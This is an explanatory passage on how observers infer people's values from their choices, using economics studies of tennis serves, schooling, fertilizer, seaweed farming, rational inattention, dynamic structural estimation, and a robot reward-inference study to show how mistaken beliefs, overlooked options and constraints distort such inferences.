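Professional tennis is the closest that ordinary life comes to such an experiment. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether servers aimed to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. They used the results to estimate how often each kind of serve went in and how often the server then won the point. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% only by choosing better directions, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. The gain is large because small advantages on each point add up over a game. For example, a server who wins 55% of points wins about 62% of games.

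Nadal presumably wanted to win, so something else was wrong. Anderson and colleagues fitted a model of each player's beliefs to his serves and found that his choices were close to the best response to those beliefs. They conclude that the main problem was mistaken beliefs rather than an inability to work out a good strategy.

How far to trust the recovered beliefs depends on how far ahead the players were thinking. When Nadal served to Roger Federer, he won 79% of his service games. If the model assumes that he planned for the whole game, it can explain his serves only with beliefs so pessimistic that he would expect to win 64%. If it assumes that he thought only about the current point, the beliefs imply 81%. Of the ten pairings examined most closely, a model with a short planning horizon fitted best in seven, the whole-game model in one, and a plain statistical description of the serves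 in two. Even an observer who knows what a player wants will therefore infer the wrong beliefs if they are wrong about how the player plans.

Most people's goals are less certain than a tennis player's. An and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes recover values and beliefs together if something, such as the end of a contract, changes how much the future matters without changing either. For example, a tenant who will leave after next season decides each season whether to spread lime, which can improve the soil only a season later. In the last season the tenant has nothing to gain from lime, so the choice depends only on the cost and bother of spreading it. If *σ* is 10 and the tenant spreads lime 27% of the time in the last season, spreading must be worth 10 less to the tenant than not spreading. If the tenant spreads it half the time in the season before, the expected benefit must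 be worth 10. And if better soil would be worth 40 to the tenant, the tenant must think that lime works a quarter of the time.

An and colleagues get the 40 by assuming that one action has a reward of zero in every state, which is the anchor assumption again. They also assume that the discount factor is known, that people do not revise their beliefs as they go, and that the observer already knows some of those beliefs. The method also needs a lot of data. With three possible income levels and no record of the final period, it needs six consecutive periods of choices, or four if the observer knows everything the person believes about one of the actions. If there is no final period, the observer needs another variable that affects rewards in a simple way and that people forecast correctly, such as a national economic statistic.

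The researchers applied the method to American survey data on whether married women worked. Low-income households were too optimistic about their incomes rising. The model predicts that with correct beliefs, women in low- and middle-income households would work more and those in high-income households would work less. A standard model would have attributed these differences to how much the women liked working. But nobody asked these women what they expected, and if people learn as they get older, the method will mistake some of that learning for something else.

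Kristensen and Zhu (2026) find a similar limit in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, which considers people who start with some belief about their options and can spend time or effort to learn more. An observer who has recorded everything that makes people differ can infer even their starting beliefs from their choices. If people also differ in ways the observer has not recorded, the observer can do this only by assuming that the starting beliefs are not too far from the truth, which is a weaker form of the assumption the observer was trying to avoid.

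### Changing what people believe

An experimenter can also give people information about probabilities and see whether their choices change. This information should not change their values, so a person who chooses differently after hearing it was probably acting on a different belief before.

*The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) reports an experiment of this kind in the Dominican Republic, where 80 to 90% of young people finished primary school but only 25 to 30% finished secondary school. In a survey of 1,500 households, men in their thirties who had stopped after secondary school earned 41% more on average than those who had stopped after primary school. An observer could easily have concluded that Dominican teenagers disliked school or cared little about the future.

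Jensen asked 2,250 boys in their last year of primary school what they expected to earn in their thirties if they left school immediately and if they finished secondary school. He also asked what they thought men with each level of schooling earned across the country. The second question matters because a boy might know the national figures and still expect less for himself, perhaps because his school is bad or because employers discriminate. The boys thought schooling raised earnings very little. More than 70% said they had learned about earnings mainly from people in their own community, which in a poor neighborhood would leave out many of the people who had benefited from schooling.

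At some of the schools, chosen at random, the interviewer ended by reading out the earnings figures from the household survey. Four to six months later, the boys who had heard them expected a much larger earnings gain from secondary school than the other boys did. Over the next four years, they completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education* reports a gain of 0.23 years for every $100 spent.

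The effect depended on family income. Schooling rose by 0.33 years among the least poor boys but did not rise among the poorest, whose beliefs had changed just as much. Without the questions about beliefs, a researcher might have concluded that the poorest boys had ignored the message or did not care about earning more. Jensen attributes the result to their families being unable to afford secondary school, however much it would raise the boys' later earnings. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody offered the poorest families money along with the information. Doing so would have been equivalent to crossing the loan and the forecast in the farmer's case.

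The experiment is also stronger evidence that beliefs affect schooling than that the boys' beliefs were wrong. Men who finished secondary school may have earned more partly because they were more able or better connected. If so, a boy who expected to gain less than 41% could have been right. Jensen did not treat the survey answers as precise. About 10% of the boys could not answer, and the questions left unclear whether "expect" meant the average or the most likely figure.

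Encouragement is a rival explanation for results like these. A visitor who talks about the rewards of school may inspire a boy without changing any of his estimates. A message that is good news for some people and bad news for others can help separate the two explanations. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) used such a message, a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, in an experiment in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Villages were randomly assigned to receive the forecast, insurance, or neither, and the researchers recorded when farmers had expected the rains. Farmers planted less land if the forecast was worse than they had expected, and spent more on seed, fertilizer and other inputs if it was better. Encouragement would have pushed both groups in the same direction. The two responses partly cancel out in an average over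 all farmers, so an experimenter who looked only at the average might have concluded that beliefs about the monsoon hardly mattered.

### When people distrust the message

Information can reveal people's values only if they believe it. Suppose the farmer who puts the chance of a good year at 1 in 4 hears a forecast of 1 in 2. The farmer will buy fertilizer only if the new belief is above 1 in 3, which means moving more than a third of the way toward the forecast. A farmer who moves a quarter of the way ends up at about 31% and doesn't buy. An experimenter who assumes that the farmer accepted the forecast will mistake this refusal for a dislike of fertilizer.

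Researchers can ask farmers to estimate the chance with beans again after they hear the forecast. A farmer who still puts it at 1 in 4 has rejected the forecast, so the refusal is no new evidence about the farmer's values. A farmer who now puts it at 1 in 2 and still refuses has some other reason. People may also repeat a number back to be polite, so it is better to ask some time later, as Jensen did, and to send a different interviewer.

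A farmer in Uganda who refused to buy fertilizer because he suspected the shop of diluting it would have a good reason. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, bought fertilizer in local markets there and had it tested. On average, 30% of the nutrient was missing. If the extra harvest in the invented example shrank by the same proportion, fertilizer would pay 42 in a good year, and the average gain after costs would fall from 10 to 1.

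In the Morogoro region of Tanzania, farmers had similar suspicions. Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021), in *Misperceived Quality*, sampled fertilizer from all the region's sellers and found that it met nutrient standards. Much of it had visibly deteriorated, though, and farmers wrongly took its appearance as a sign of its nutrient content, so they were willing to pay less for it. The contrast with Uganda may reflect differences in markets or in sampling and testing methods.

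Asking farmers about fertilizer quality would show the observer that doubt was the obstacle, and a laboratory test would show whether to reassure them. The fertilizer in Morogoro was sound, so a trusted source could tell farmers that. In the Ugandan markets, the same message would have persuaded farmers to pay full price for fertilizer missing nearly a third of its nutrient.

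## Allowing for options people did not notice

Some farmers may not know that fertilizer exists, so they can't have doubts about its quality. Others know about it but don't think of it during the few weeks when they have to buy it. Still others consider buying it but overlook something that would change their minds, such as a refund on unopened bags.

An interviewer can separate these cases by asking the farmer, in order, which purchases they thought about this spring, whether they have heard of fertilizer, and what terms the shop offers. The first question should not name any purchases, and all three should wait until planting is over so that they don't act as reminders.

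### How far inattention can shift an estimate

Suppose that 30% of the farmers in a district buy fertilizer. The softmax rule, which economists call a logit when there are two options, implies that the utility of buying minus the utility of not buying is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, in units of *σ*, so the typical farmer seems to be better off without fertilizer.

Now suppose that only 40% of the farmers considered buying. Three quarters of those farmers bought, so their utility from buying is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The sign has flipped. If *σ* is 10, buying is worse by 8.5 on the first estimate and better by 11 on the second. (The second estimate describes the other 60% only if they have similar values. Farmers with poor soil may have had less reason to think about fertilizer.)

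If *φ* is the share of farmers who consider buying and *u* is their utility from it, the share who buy is

*φ* · exp(*u*) / (1 + exp(*u*))

Any *φ* from just over 30% to 100% can produce a 30% purchase rate, so an observer who knows nothing about *φ* can conclude only that *u* is at least −0.85.

The two accounts also imply different ways to get more farmers to use fertilizer. The table uses a *σ* of 10 and the assumption that only farmers already considering fertilizer notice a discount.

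| | All farmers considered buying | 40% considered buying |
|---|---|---|
| Share who buy now | 30% | 30% |
| Share who buy if the price falls from 20 to 10 | 54% | 36% |
| Share who buy if every farmer gets a reminder | 30% | 75% |

### What experienced seaweed farmers overlooked

People can overlook a feature of something they have worked with for many years. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had grown the crop for 18 years on average. These farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. With several harvests a year, they had plenty of chances to learn what worked.

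In a survey of 489 farmers, nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines and what the best distance between pods was. But 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one version, farmers cut their pods as usual, and the team sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. The median farmer could have earned an estimated 7% more by planting only the best of these three sizes. In the other version, which tested a wider range of weights, the estimated gain was 38%. Farmers had done much better on the distance between pods, which they did notice. Of the two distances tested, 15 centimeters was better for 80% of them, and most already used about that distance. The income gains are projected from the trial harvests and assume that prices would not fall if everyone grew more.

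The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, but their pod sizes did not change significantly afterward. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot and talked him through it. About two months later, these farmers' pod sizes had increased by about 7 grams relative to a control group's, from a typical weight of around 100 grams. This effect is only weakly significant, and it is not significant when the analysis compares each farmer with himself over time. There is stronger evidence that the farmers responded more to the table than to the trial alone. They may have taken the table as advice, although only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the recommendation of the government or a charity.

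Hanna and colleagues explain why experience had not corrected the mistake. A farmer who starts out thinking that pod size probably doesn't matter pays no attention to it, so he cuts pods of many sizes. This amounts to an experiment every season, but he doesn't know which sizes went where, so he can't connect them with the harvest and notices nothing that contradicts his first guess. In their model, there is no limit to how much a farmer can lose this way, even if paying attention would take very little effort.

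An observer who assumed that these farmers had learned everything important in 18 years would think they disliked measuring pods enough to give up a large raise to avoid it.

### Inferring what people considered

An observer often has only a record of purchases and cannot ask what people noticed. The observer then has to assume something about how attention works, because otherwise any choice could mean that the person noticed no other option.

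In 2012 the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed the mild assumption that removing an option a person has not noticed does not change what else the person notices. Suppose a farmer buys maize seed from a shelf that also holds bean seed and fertilizer. One day the fertilizer is out of stock, and the farmer buys bean seed instead of maize seed. The farmer must have noticed the fertilizer before, or its absence would have made no difference. Since the farmer noticed it and still took maize seed, the farmer prefers maize seed to fertilizer.

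This restriction doesn't help when people choose consistently. If someone's choice never changes when the options they didn't choose disappear, they may like the chosen option best, or it may be the only one they notice. Either explanation could fit the farmer who refuses fertilizer every spring.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, look at how demand responds to changes in the options, such as a change in price. In standard models where people consider every option, these responses are symmetric, so a small price rise at one shop sends as many customers to a second shop as the same rise at the second would send to the first. The responses stop being symmetric if a change in price also affects which options people consider. They prove that an observer can use this asymmetry to calculate how likely people were to consider each option.

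For example, suppose that everyone in a village buys fertilizer from shop A or shop B. Out of habit, 60% go to A, while the other 40% compare the two. Those who compare are evenly split, so B has 20% of the customers. Let *σ* be 10. If B raises its price by 1, its share falls to 19%. If A raises its price by 1 instead, and nobody new starts comparing, B's share should rise by the same amount, to 21%. If it rises to 26.25%, which is 1.25 times the expected share, the number of people comparing must have grown by a quarter, here from 40% to 50%. To learn these percentages, the observer also needs to see what people choose when A's price is so high that everyone compares.

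The calculation assumes that B's price has no effect on who compares the shops. A shortage of cash could also mislead the observer. If A is the more expensive shop, a price rise there drives away every customer who could only just afford it, and these customers will look as if they had begun to pay attention. The observer should find out how much cash people have before attributing an asymmetry to attention.

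In the working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017) report a laboratory experiment in which they used only people's final choices to recover both their preferences and the options they had considered. They also applied the method to hotel bookings on Expedia and to choices of prescription-drug insurance in Medicare.

### Choosing how closely to look

People can also look at an option more or less closely. Models of rational inattention treat this as a decision: information costs time or effort, and people acquire as much as seems worthwhile. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what choices look like if the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, as Claude Shannon's information theory measures it. Kristensen and Zhu build on their formula, in which the probability of choosing option *j* is

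*P_j = w_j* exp(*v_j*/*λ*) / Σ *w_k* exp(*v_k*/*λ*)

Here *v_j* is what option *j* is really worth to the person, and *λ* is how much value they give up to get a unit of information. The weight *w_j* is the probability, in the person's view before looking, that they will choose *j*. The formula is the softmax rule with *λ* in place of *σ* and a weight on each option.

Suppose a farmer can study weather forecasts before planting. Buying fertilizer gains 40 in a good year and loses 20 in a bad one. The farmer cares only about money, initially puts the chance of a good year at 1 in 4, and has a *λ* of 20. The best plan is to study the forecasts just enough to buy in 74% of good years and 12% of bad ones. An observer who applies the ordinary softmax rule to these figures will wrongly conclude that buying is worth about 21 to the farmer in a good year and −39 in a bad one, as if the farmer disliked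 fertilizer by an amount worth 19. The observer has left out the weight on buying, which is only 28% because the farmer starts out thinking a good year is unlikely.

If information costs too much, the farmer won't look at all. When *λ* is above about 76, this farmer never looks and never buys. A neighbor with the same values who starts from a belief of 1 in 2 doesn't look when *λ* is above about 42, and always buys.

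Kristensen and Zhu work out what a researcher can learn from choices like these. They divide the value of each option into a part the person knows, such as the price, and a part the person is unsure about. Both parts and the cost of information depend on characteristics that the researcher records, and perhaps on others that the researcher does not. They use Shannon's measure of information and assume that the person's starting belief about the uncertain part depends on neither the known part nor the cost of information. The recorded characteristics must vary enough and be independent of the unrecorded ones, and the researcher must know which of them affect which part of the model. The table gives their main results, in which values are identified up to a choice of zero and unit.

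| What the researcher wants to know | If the researcher has recorded all relevant differences | If some differences are unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the uncertain part | Identified, even if starting beliefs are wrong | Identified, even if starting beliefs are wrong |
| Cost of information | Identified | Identified if part of its formula is known |
| Value of the known part | Identified if starting beliefs are known, or if part of its formula is | Identified if part of its formula is known and starting beliefs are mostly known or nearly correct |
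| Starting beliefs | Identified once the rest is | No result without very strong assumptions |

The farmer's case illustrates the first row. The weights depend on what the farmer expected, so they are the same in good years and bad ones. Any difference in behavior must come from what fertilizer was really worth. But this works only for people who sometimes choose the option. If the weight on buying is zero, the farmer never buys, whatever fertilizer is worth, and we can infer very little about the farmer's values from the refusals.

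Using Shannon's measure means making a strong assumption about how people pay attention. In 2015, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test that assumes very little about the cost of information. The observer must know both the true circumstances and what people chose. The test first checks that people could not have done better by taking a different action, given what their choices imply they knew. It then checks that they could not have gained by swapping how closely they looked at two decisions. A farmer who studied the forecasts carefully when buying for one field, but only glanced at them when buying for ten, would fail the second check.

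Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, ran a test of this kind on about 140,000 videos. They treated the viewers of each category of video as a single decision maker. The circumstance was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day, and the action was how many comments it had after two days and how far likes outnumbered dislikes. Viewers in 10 of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed the test, so some combination of values and attention costs could explain their behavior. Only two of these categories passed when attention costs had to follow Shannon's measure, though the other eight came close. Kristensen and Zhu's results depend on that measure, so researchers should test whether it fits before relying on those results.

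Hoiles and colleagues predicted commenting behavior with 83% accuracy and conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. The data don't support this conclusion well, because a video with more viewers will get more comments even if each viewer is equally likely to write one. The formula they fitted to their data implies that a video with ten times as many views gets only 7.6 times as many comments, so each view of a popular video was slightly less likely to lead to a comment.

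### When a machine assumes the wrong options

A machine that learns from people's choices also has to assume which options they were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot that watches someone shop for peanuts. The store has a flashy, expensive pack and a dull, cheap one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If the robot assumes that the shopper saw both, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

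Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on grids that contained lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among the options they had. The robot inferred the person's values from this path while assuming a different set of options, then chose its own path. The table shows how many points the robot lost, on average, compared with a robot given the person's real options.

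| Options the robot assumed | Had the person considered the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The mistakes did little harm on average when the person had considered the best option. The large loss in the last row comes from a few extreme cases. Suppose the person is choosing between only two paths, both bad, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list leaves out the worse path but includes several good ones, the person seems to have picked the worst path available. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact they dislike both.

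A longer list makes this less likely, so Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This would not help the farmer who has never thought of fertilizer, because a system that assumes the farmer considered it makes the mistake in the fourth row, as the robot did with the peanuts. A list that is too long is also harder to correct. If the list is too short, the person may eventually do something that isn't on it, which reveals the error, but nothing the person does can contradict a list that includes everything.

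Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. Asking the shopper about the cheaper pack, for example, would reveal that they had not seen it. The researchers drew most of the sets of options at random, so their averages do not show how much harm to expect when real people overlook options. In the one case they based on a plausible human bias, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal and so missed a path that avoided the lava, and the robot lost 0.67 points.

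### Whether ignoring something shows indifference

Someone might object that what people ignore is itself evidence of what they value. A rich person who never looks at coupons probably doesn't care about saving a few cents. The theory of rational inattention partly supports this reasoning. If looking takes effort worth 1, and a person thinks they have a 1 in 10 chance of finding something useful, not looking implies that they expect it to be worth less than 10 to them.

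But the observer needs to know that the person put the chance at 1 in 10. Someone who put it at 1 in 100 would ignore a find worth almost 100. Ignoring something therefore depends on both beliefs and values, just as refusing to buy it does. Hanna and colleagues point out that models of rational inattention assume people know what deserves their attention, whereas the seaweed farmers had never found out. They also mention doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might affect how many mothers died in childbirth, and it would be absurd to conclude from this that the doctors did not care whether their patients lived.

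As with mistaken beliefs, a better test is to tell people what they have missed. The seaweed farmers seem to have responded, so they probably cared about their harvests all along. People who don't respond may face some other obstacle. In Nairobi, the exercises that drew attention to the stove's savings did not raise demand, but credit did, so indifference to the savings is a poor explanation for low demand.

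People sometimes ignore things on purpose. A man who has given up gambling may avoid thinking about the betting shop on his street. If an app reminds him of it and he goes in, an observer could take this as proof that he had wanted to bet but had forgotten about the shop. Asking him beforehand whether he wants such reminders would give better evidence of his values.

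## Estimating values, beliefs and constraints together

A farmer can be short of cash, afraid of a bad year, pessimistic and forgetful at once, and few experimenters can afford to test every combination. Even a large experiment shows only how people respond to the offers it included, but a government may want to know how they would respond to a bigger loan or a higher price. Structural estimation addresses both problems by including all these obstacles in a single model.

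### A model with two unknowns

Suppose 20% of the farmers in a district normally buy fertilizer, and 50% of a randomly chosen group buy it when offered a loan. An economist who sees only the first figure and assumes that everyone could pay will calculate the utility of buying as ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39 in units of *σ*, so the typical farmer would seem clearly better off without fertilizer.

Now let *κ* be the share of farmers who can pay without a loan, and *u* the utility of buying. The two purchase rates give two equations:

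*κ* · exp(*u*) / (1 + exp(*u*)) = 0.2

exp(*u*) / (1 + exp(*u*)) = 0.5

The second equation gives *u* = 0, so the typical farmer is indifferent. The first equation then gives *κ* = 0.4, so 60% of farmers could not pay. The formula is the same as the one for inattention in the last section, except that *κ* is the share who can pay instead of the share who consider buying. Therefore, if the loan offer also reminded farmers about fertilizer, *κ* is the share who could pay and had thought of buying it.

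The answer depends on the assumption that the loan completely removes the cash shortage and changes nothing else. The table shows how the estimates change if the assumption is wrong.

| What the loan did | Utility of buying without the loan | Share who can pay without it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the shortage for everyone and changed nothing else | 0 | 40% |
| Removed it for only three quarters of the farmers who were short | 0.41 | 33% |
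| Removed it for everyone, but also made buying more attractive by 0.4 because some did not expect to repay | −0.4 | 50% |

Every row fits both purchase rates exactly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The calculation also assumes that farmers with and without cash like fertilizer equally. Without that assumption, the share who can pay could be anything from 20% to 70%. At 20%, all the farmers who can pay buy fertilizer, and at 70%, all the farmers who are short of cash would buy it with a loan. A survey of how much cash farmers had at planting would measure *κ* directly, and the economist could then use the second purchase rate to check the assumptions.

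### Writing down the farmer's problem

These two equations describe a single spring, but this year's purchase can affect next year's cash. To account for that, an economist lists what the farmer knows, can do and cares about, then decides which of these to measure, which to assume and which to estimate.

Suppose that a farmer who buys fertilizer and then has a bad year is short of cash the next spring and has to skip a year. In every other case the farmer has the 20 again. The economist might divide up the problem like this:

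| Part of the model | Value in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What the farmer can do | Buy or not buy with cash in hand; only not buy when short | Measured each spring |
| Farmer's belief about the chance of a good year | 1 in 2 | Measured by asking |
| Discount factor, *β* | 0.9 per year | Assumed |
| Noise in choices, *σ* | 10 | Assumed |
| Average gain from buying, less any dislike, *g* | Unknown | Estimated |

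Researchers usually assume a value for the discount factor, which can introduce error. Hao and colleagues note that researchers who estimate it often find people less patient than others assume.

Next, the economist writes down how this year's choice affects later ones. Let *D* be how much better off the farmer is with cash at the start of spring than without it. Buying brings *g* this year, but half the time it costs the farmer *D* next year, which is worth 0.9*D* today. So buying is better than not buying by *g* − 0.45*D*. A farmer who is short of cash cannot buy this spring but will have cash next spring, and the same is true of a farmer who has cash and does not buy. *D* is therefore just the value of having the choice, which under the softmax rule is

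*D* = 10 ln(1 + exp((*g* − 0.45*D*)/10))

*D* appears on both sides because cash next spring is valuable partly for what it makes possible the spring after.

### Solving the problem again and again

John Rust developed the standard way to estimate such a model in the 1980s, starting with a study of when to replace bus engines. His nested fixed point method has two loops. The inner loop computes how a person would behave given a guess at the unknowns. The outer loop compares that behavior with the recorded choices, revises the guess and repeats the process.

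In general, the inner loop has to find the value *V(s)* of every state, given trial parameters *θ*:

*V(s) = σ log Σ exp([r_θ(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/σ)*

The outer sum runs over the available actions. To solve for *V*, a computer puts a guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as a better guess, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The final *V* is called a fixed point.

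For the farmer, suppose the first trial value of *g* is 10. Starting from a guess of 0, *D* goes to 13.1, 9.2, 10.3 and 10.0, then settles at about 10.04. Buying is then better by about 5.5, and the farmer buys in 63.4% of the springs when cash is available. That figure would be 44% if *g* were 0 and 79% if it were 20. If the records show 63.4%, the outer loop stops at 10. With more data and more unknowns, the loop searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to all the recorded choices together.

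Since fertilizer gains 10 on average in money, an estimate of 10 means that the farmer does not dislike it. An economist who ignored next year's cash would put *g* at 5.5 and report a dislike worth 4.5. If the assumed discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same records would give a *g* of 8.

This method becomes slow in realistic problems because the computer has to solve the whole model for every trial value. If cash, grain, land, soil quality, debt and expected rainfall each have ten levels, the model has a million states. Rawat and Rust explain that the inner loop usually uses a technique that needs few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states.

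### Reading future values from present choices

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published a shortcut based on the fact that people's choices already reflect how they value the future. If a farmer with cash seldom leaves it unspent, having the choice must be worth a lot. Under the softmax rule, the exact relationship for any action *a* is

*V(s) = Q(s, a) − σ log π(a | s)*

The farmer with cash doesn't buy 36.6% of the time. This gives *D* directly as −10 ln(0.366), or about 10, so no loop is needed. The odds of buying imply that buying is better than not buying by 5.5, and adding back 0.45*D*, or 4.5, gives a *g* of 10.

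In a larger model, the researcher first estimates from the records how often people take each action in each state, then uses these frequencies to add up the rewards people can expect after each action. If the reward function is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as cost and harvest, the researcher has to do this only once, and finding the weights is then about as easy as in a model with no future rewards.

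This method loses some precision because many states appear only a few times in the data, and errors in those frequencies carry over into the estimated values. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed how to reduce this problem by using the estimated rewards to recalculate the frequencies, then estimating the rewards again. If the estimates converge as these steps are repeated, they match those from Rust's method applied to the same choices.

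Farmers also choose how much fertilizer to buy, and a researcher never sees how much the farmers who bought none would have used. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the shortcut to such joint decisions. The method uses people's previous choices to correct for unseen differences between those who choose differently now. This works if switching is costly and the previous choice does not separately affect the amount. In a simple test model, the method was hundreds of times faster than the best alternative that solved the model in full.

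### Village credit in Thailand

The Thai government gave a million baht to each of nearly 80,000 villages to start village banks. Kaboski and Townsend (2011), in *A Structural Evaluation of a Large-Scale Quasi-Experimental Microfinance Initiative*, modeled households that had uncertain incomes, faced limits on borrowing, and sometimes had the chance to make a profitable but indivisible investment. The 2008 version of the study used data on 960 households in 64 villages.

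Kaboski and Townsend estimated the model only on data from before the program. In a model like this, swings in income show how much risk a household faces. How much it saves and spends after good and bad years depends on its patience, its risk aversion and how much it can borrow. The indivisible investments help explain why similar households use a loan differently. If a pump costs 100, a household with 80 may put a loan of 20 toward it, while a household with 10 still cannot afford one and may spend the same loan on food.

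They then simulated the program and compared the simulation with what actually happened. In both, consumption rose by more than borrowing did, which they interpret as evidence of credit constraints. A household that cannot borrow after a bad year has to keep a reserve. Once it knows it can borrow, it might take a loan of 5 and also spend 10 of the reserve, so its consumption rises by 15. Someone who looked only at new loans would underestimate the effect of the old borrowing limit.

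The model also provided an estimate of what the program was worth to households. Some valued it at much more than its cost per household, but its total cost was 30% higher than its total benefits, which shows that relaxing a real constraint can cost more than people gain. A simple comparison of villages before and after the program could have shown that spending rose, but not what the change was worth to each household.

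### Seasonal migration in Bangladesh

Rural families in Bangladesh often go hungry in the months before the harvest, yet many do not send anyone to work elsewhere. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2013), in *Escaping Famine through Seasonal Migration*, offered randomly chosen households an $8.50 incentive to send someone. The incentive led 22% of households to send a migrant, and consumption at home rose significantly. This looks like a clear case of a constraint, where people wanted to go but could not afford the fare.

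Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2023), in *The Welfare Effects of Encouraging Rural–Urban Migration*, fitted a model to the experiment's results and reached a different conclusion. In the working-paper version (2020) of the model, some people are better suited to city work than others, earnings go up and down, and a trip can fail. Migrating can also be unpleasant in itself, by an amount that depends on whether the person has migrated before.

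Different results inform different parts of such a model. The rise in consumption indicates how much migrants earn. The incomes and savings of the households that respond help show whether the subsidy is helping productive workers who were stuck or poor families in a bad season. If many households stay home even when the fare is paid and they would clearly gain by going, something other than cash must be holding them back. Migration after the subsidy ends shows whether a first trip makes the next one easier.

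The researchers found that the subsidy's benefits came mainly from insuring vulnerable rural households, rather than from moving people who would be highly productive in cities but could not afford the trip. An earlier version by Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh reports that the poorest households were the most likely to migrate and gained more from the subsidy than from an unconditional cash transfer, although the two policies produced similar gains on average.

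The earlier version also found a substantial dislike of migrating, even though the model already allowed for risk and a lack of money. This dislike offsets part of what people gain from a subsidized trip. If a trip raises someone's consumption by 30 but they would pay 25 to avoid the unpleasantness, they gain only 5. An observer who attributed every refusal to constraints would count the full 30.

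The estimated dislike could include obstacles that the researchers left out, so they surveyed the same households again. The new data supported a large nonmonetary cost. The finding that this cost depends on past migration is harder to interpret. People may get used to living away from home, which would be a change in values, or they may learn that the first trip was less bad than they expected, which would be a change in beliefs. Either change would make a second trip more likely, and researchers could not tell them apart from purchase or travel records alone.

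### Bednets in Odisha

A study of bednets in the Indian state of Odisha shows how measured beliefs can help. A microlender offered its clients insecticide-treated nets, which they could pay for over a year. Each net cost 173 rupees, about three and a half days' farm wages, and needed more insecticide every six months. Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues (2014), in *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria*, report that 52% of households bought nets, and take this as a sign that lack of cash had kept earlier purchases low.

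Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, asked whether the other half of the households cared too little about the future. They had asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria within a year with no net, an untreated net or a treated net. Most people thought treated nets worked very well. They also expected an attack of malaria to cost a working man's household around 2,900 rupees on average, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation for not buying a net.

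The researchers assumed that these beliefs affect what people expect from the future but not how pleasant the present is, which lets them measure the weight people put on the future. Suppose two households have the same income and circumstances, and *σ* is 10. One thinks re-treating its net will save 10 on average in malaria costs, and the other thinks it will save 30. The first re-treats 27% of the time and the second 50%, so re-treating is worth 10 more to the second household. Since that household expects to save 20 more, a unit of later savings must count for half a unit now. The second household is indifferent, so the immediate cost and bother must equal half of 30, or 15. Without the question about beliefs, any weight on the future would fit the average choice if paired with the right amount of bother.

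The assumption would fail if confidence in a net helped people sleep better that same night. The researchers also assume that people's beliefs did not change as they used the nets.

Their model multiplies the value of everything in the future by *β*, and by another *δ* for each six months of delay. (*β* has a different meaning here than in the earlier formulas.) A *β* below 1 is called present bias, because it gives extra weight to whatever happens now. The model divides people into three types: those with no present bias, those who have it and know it, and those who have it but expect to be patient later. Choices about two future dates help to separate *δ* from *β*, but they don't determine both for people unaware of their bias, so the preferred model assumes that everyone has the same *δ*.

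The researchers used choices between earlier and later payments to help tell the types apart. About a quarter of people took a smaller payment in one month over a larger one in four months, but chose the larger one when both payments were delayed by three more months. Present bias predicts this pattern, although a household expecting to be short of cash next month might answer the same way. The researchers therefore treated the answers as imperfect signals of type.

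They estimated a *δ* of about 1, so people without present bias hardly discounted the future. For the others, *β* was 0.16 if they knew about their bias and 0.06 if they did not. For those unaware of their bias, a future benefit of 100 rupees counts for 6 today. When the researchers assumed that everyone was of one type and had no present bias, the estimate of *δ* fell to 0.01, which would make the whole population implausibly impatient.

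The conclusion that many people discount the future heavily is better supported than the exact division into types. The researchers estimate that 36% of people have no present bias, 48% have it without knowing it, and 16% have it and know it. But their formula ties all three shares to a single number, so any estimate of the first share fixes the other two. People's answers about money barely helped to distinguish the types, since the estimated share without present bias was 35% among people whose answers suggested they had none and 36% among everyone else. When the researchers allowed *δ* to differ between people with and without present bias, the two values of *β* reversed order, to 0.05 and 0.10.

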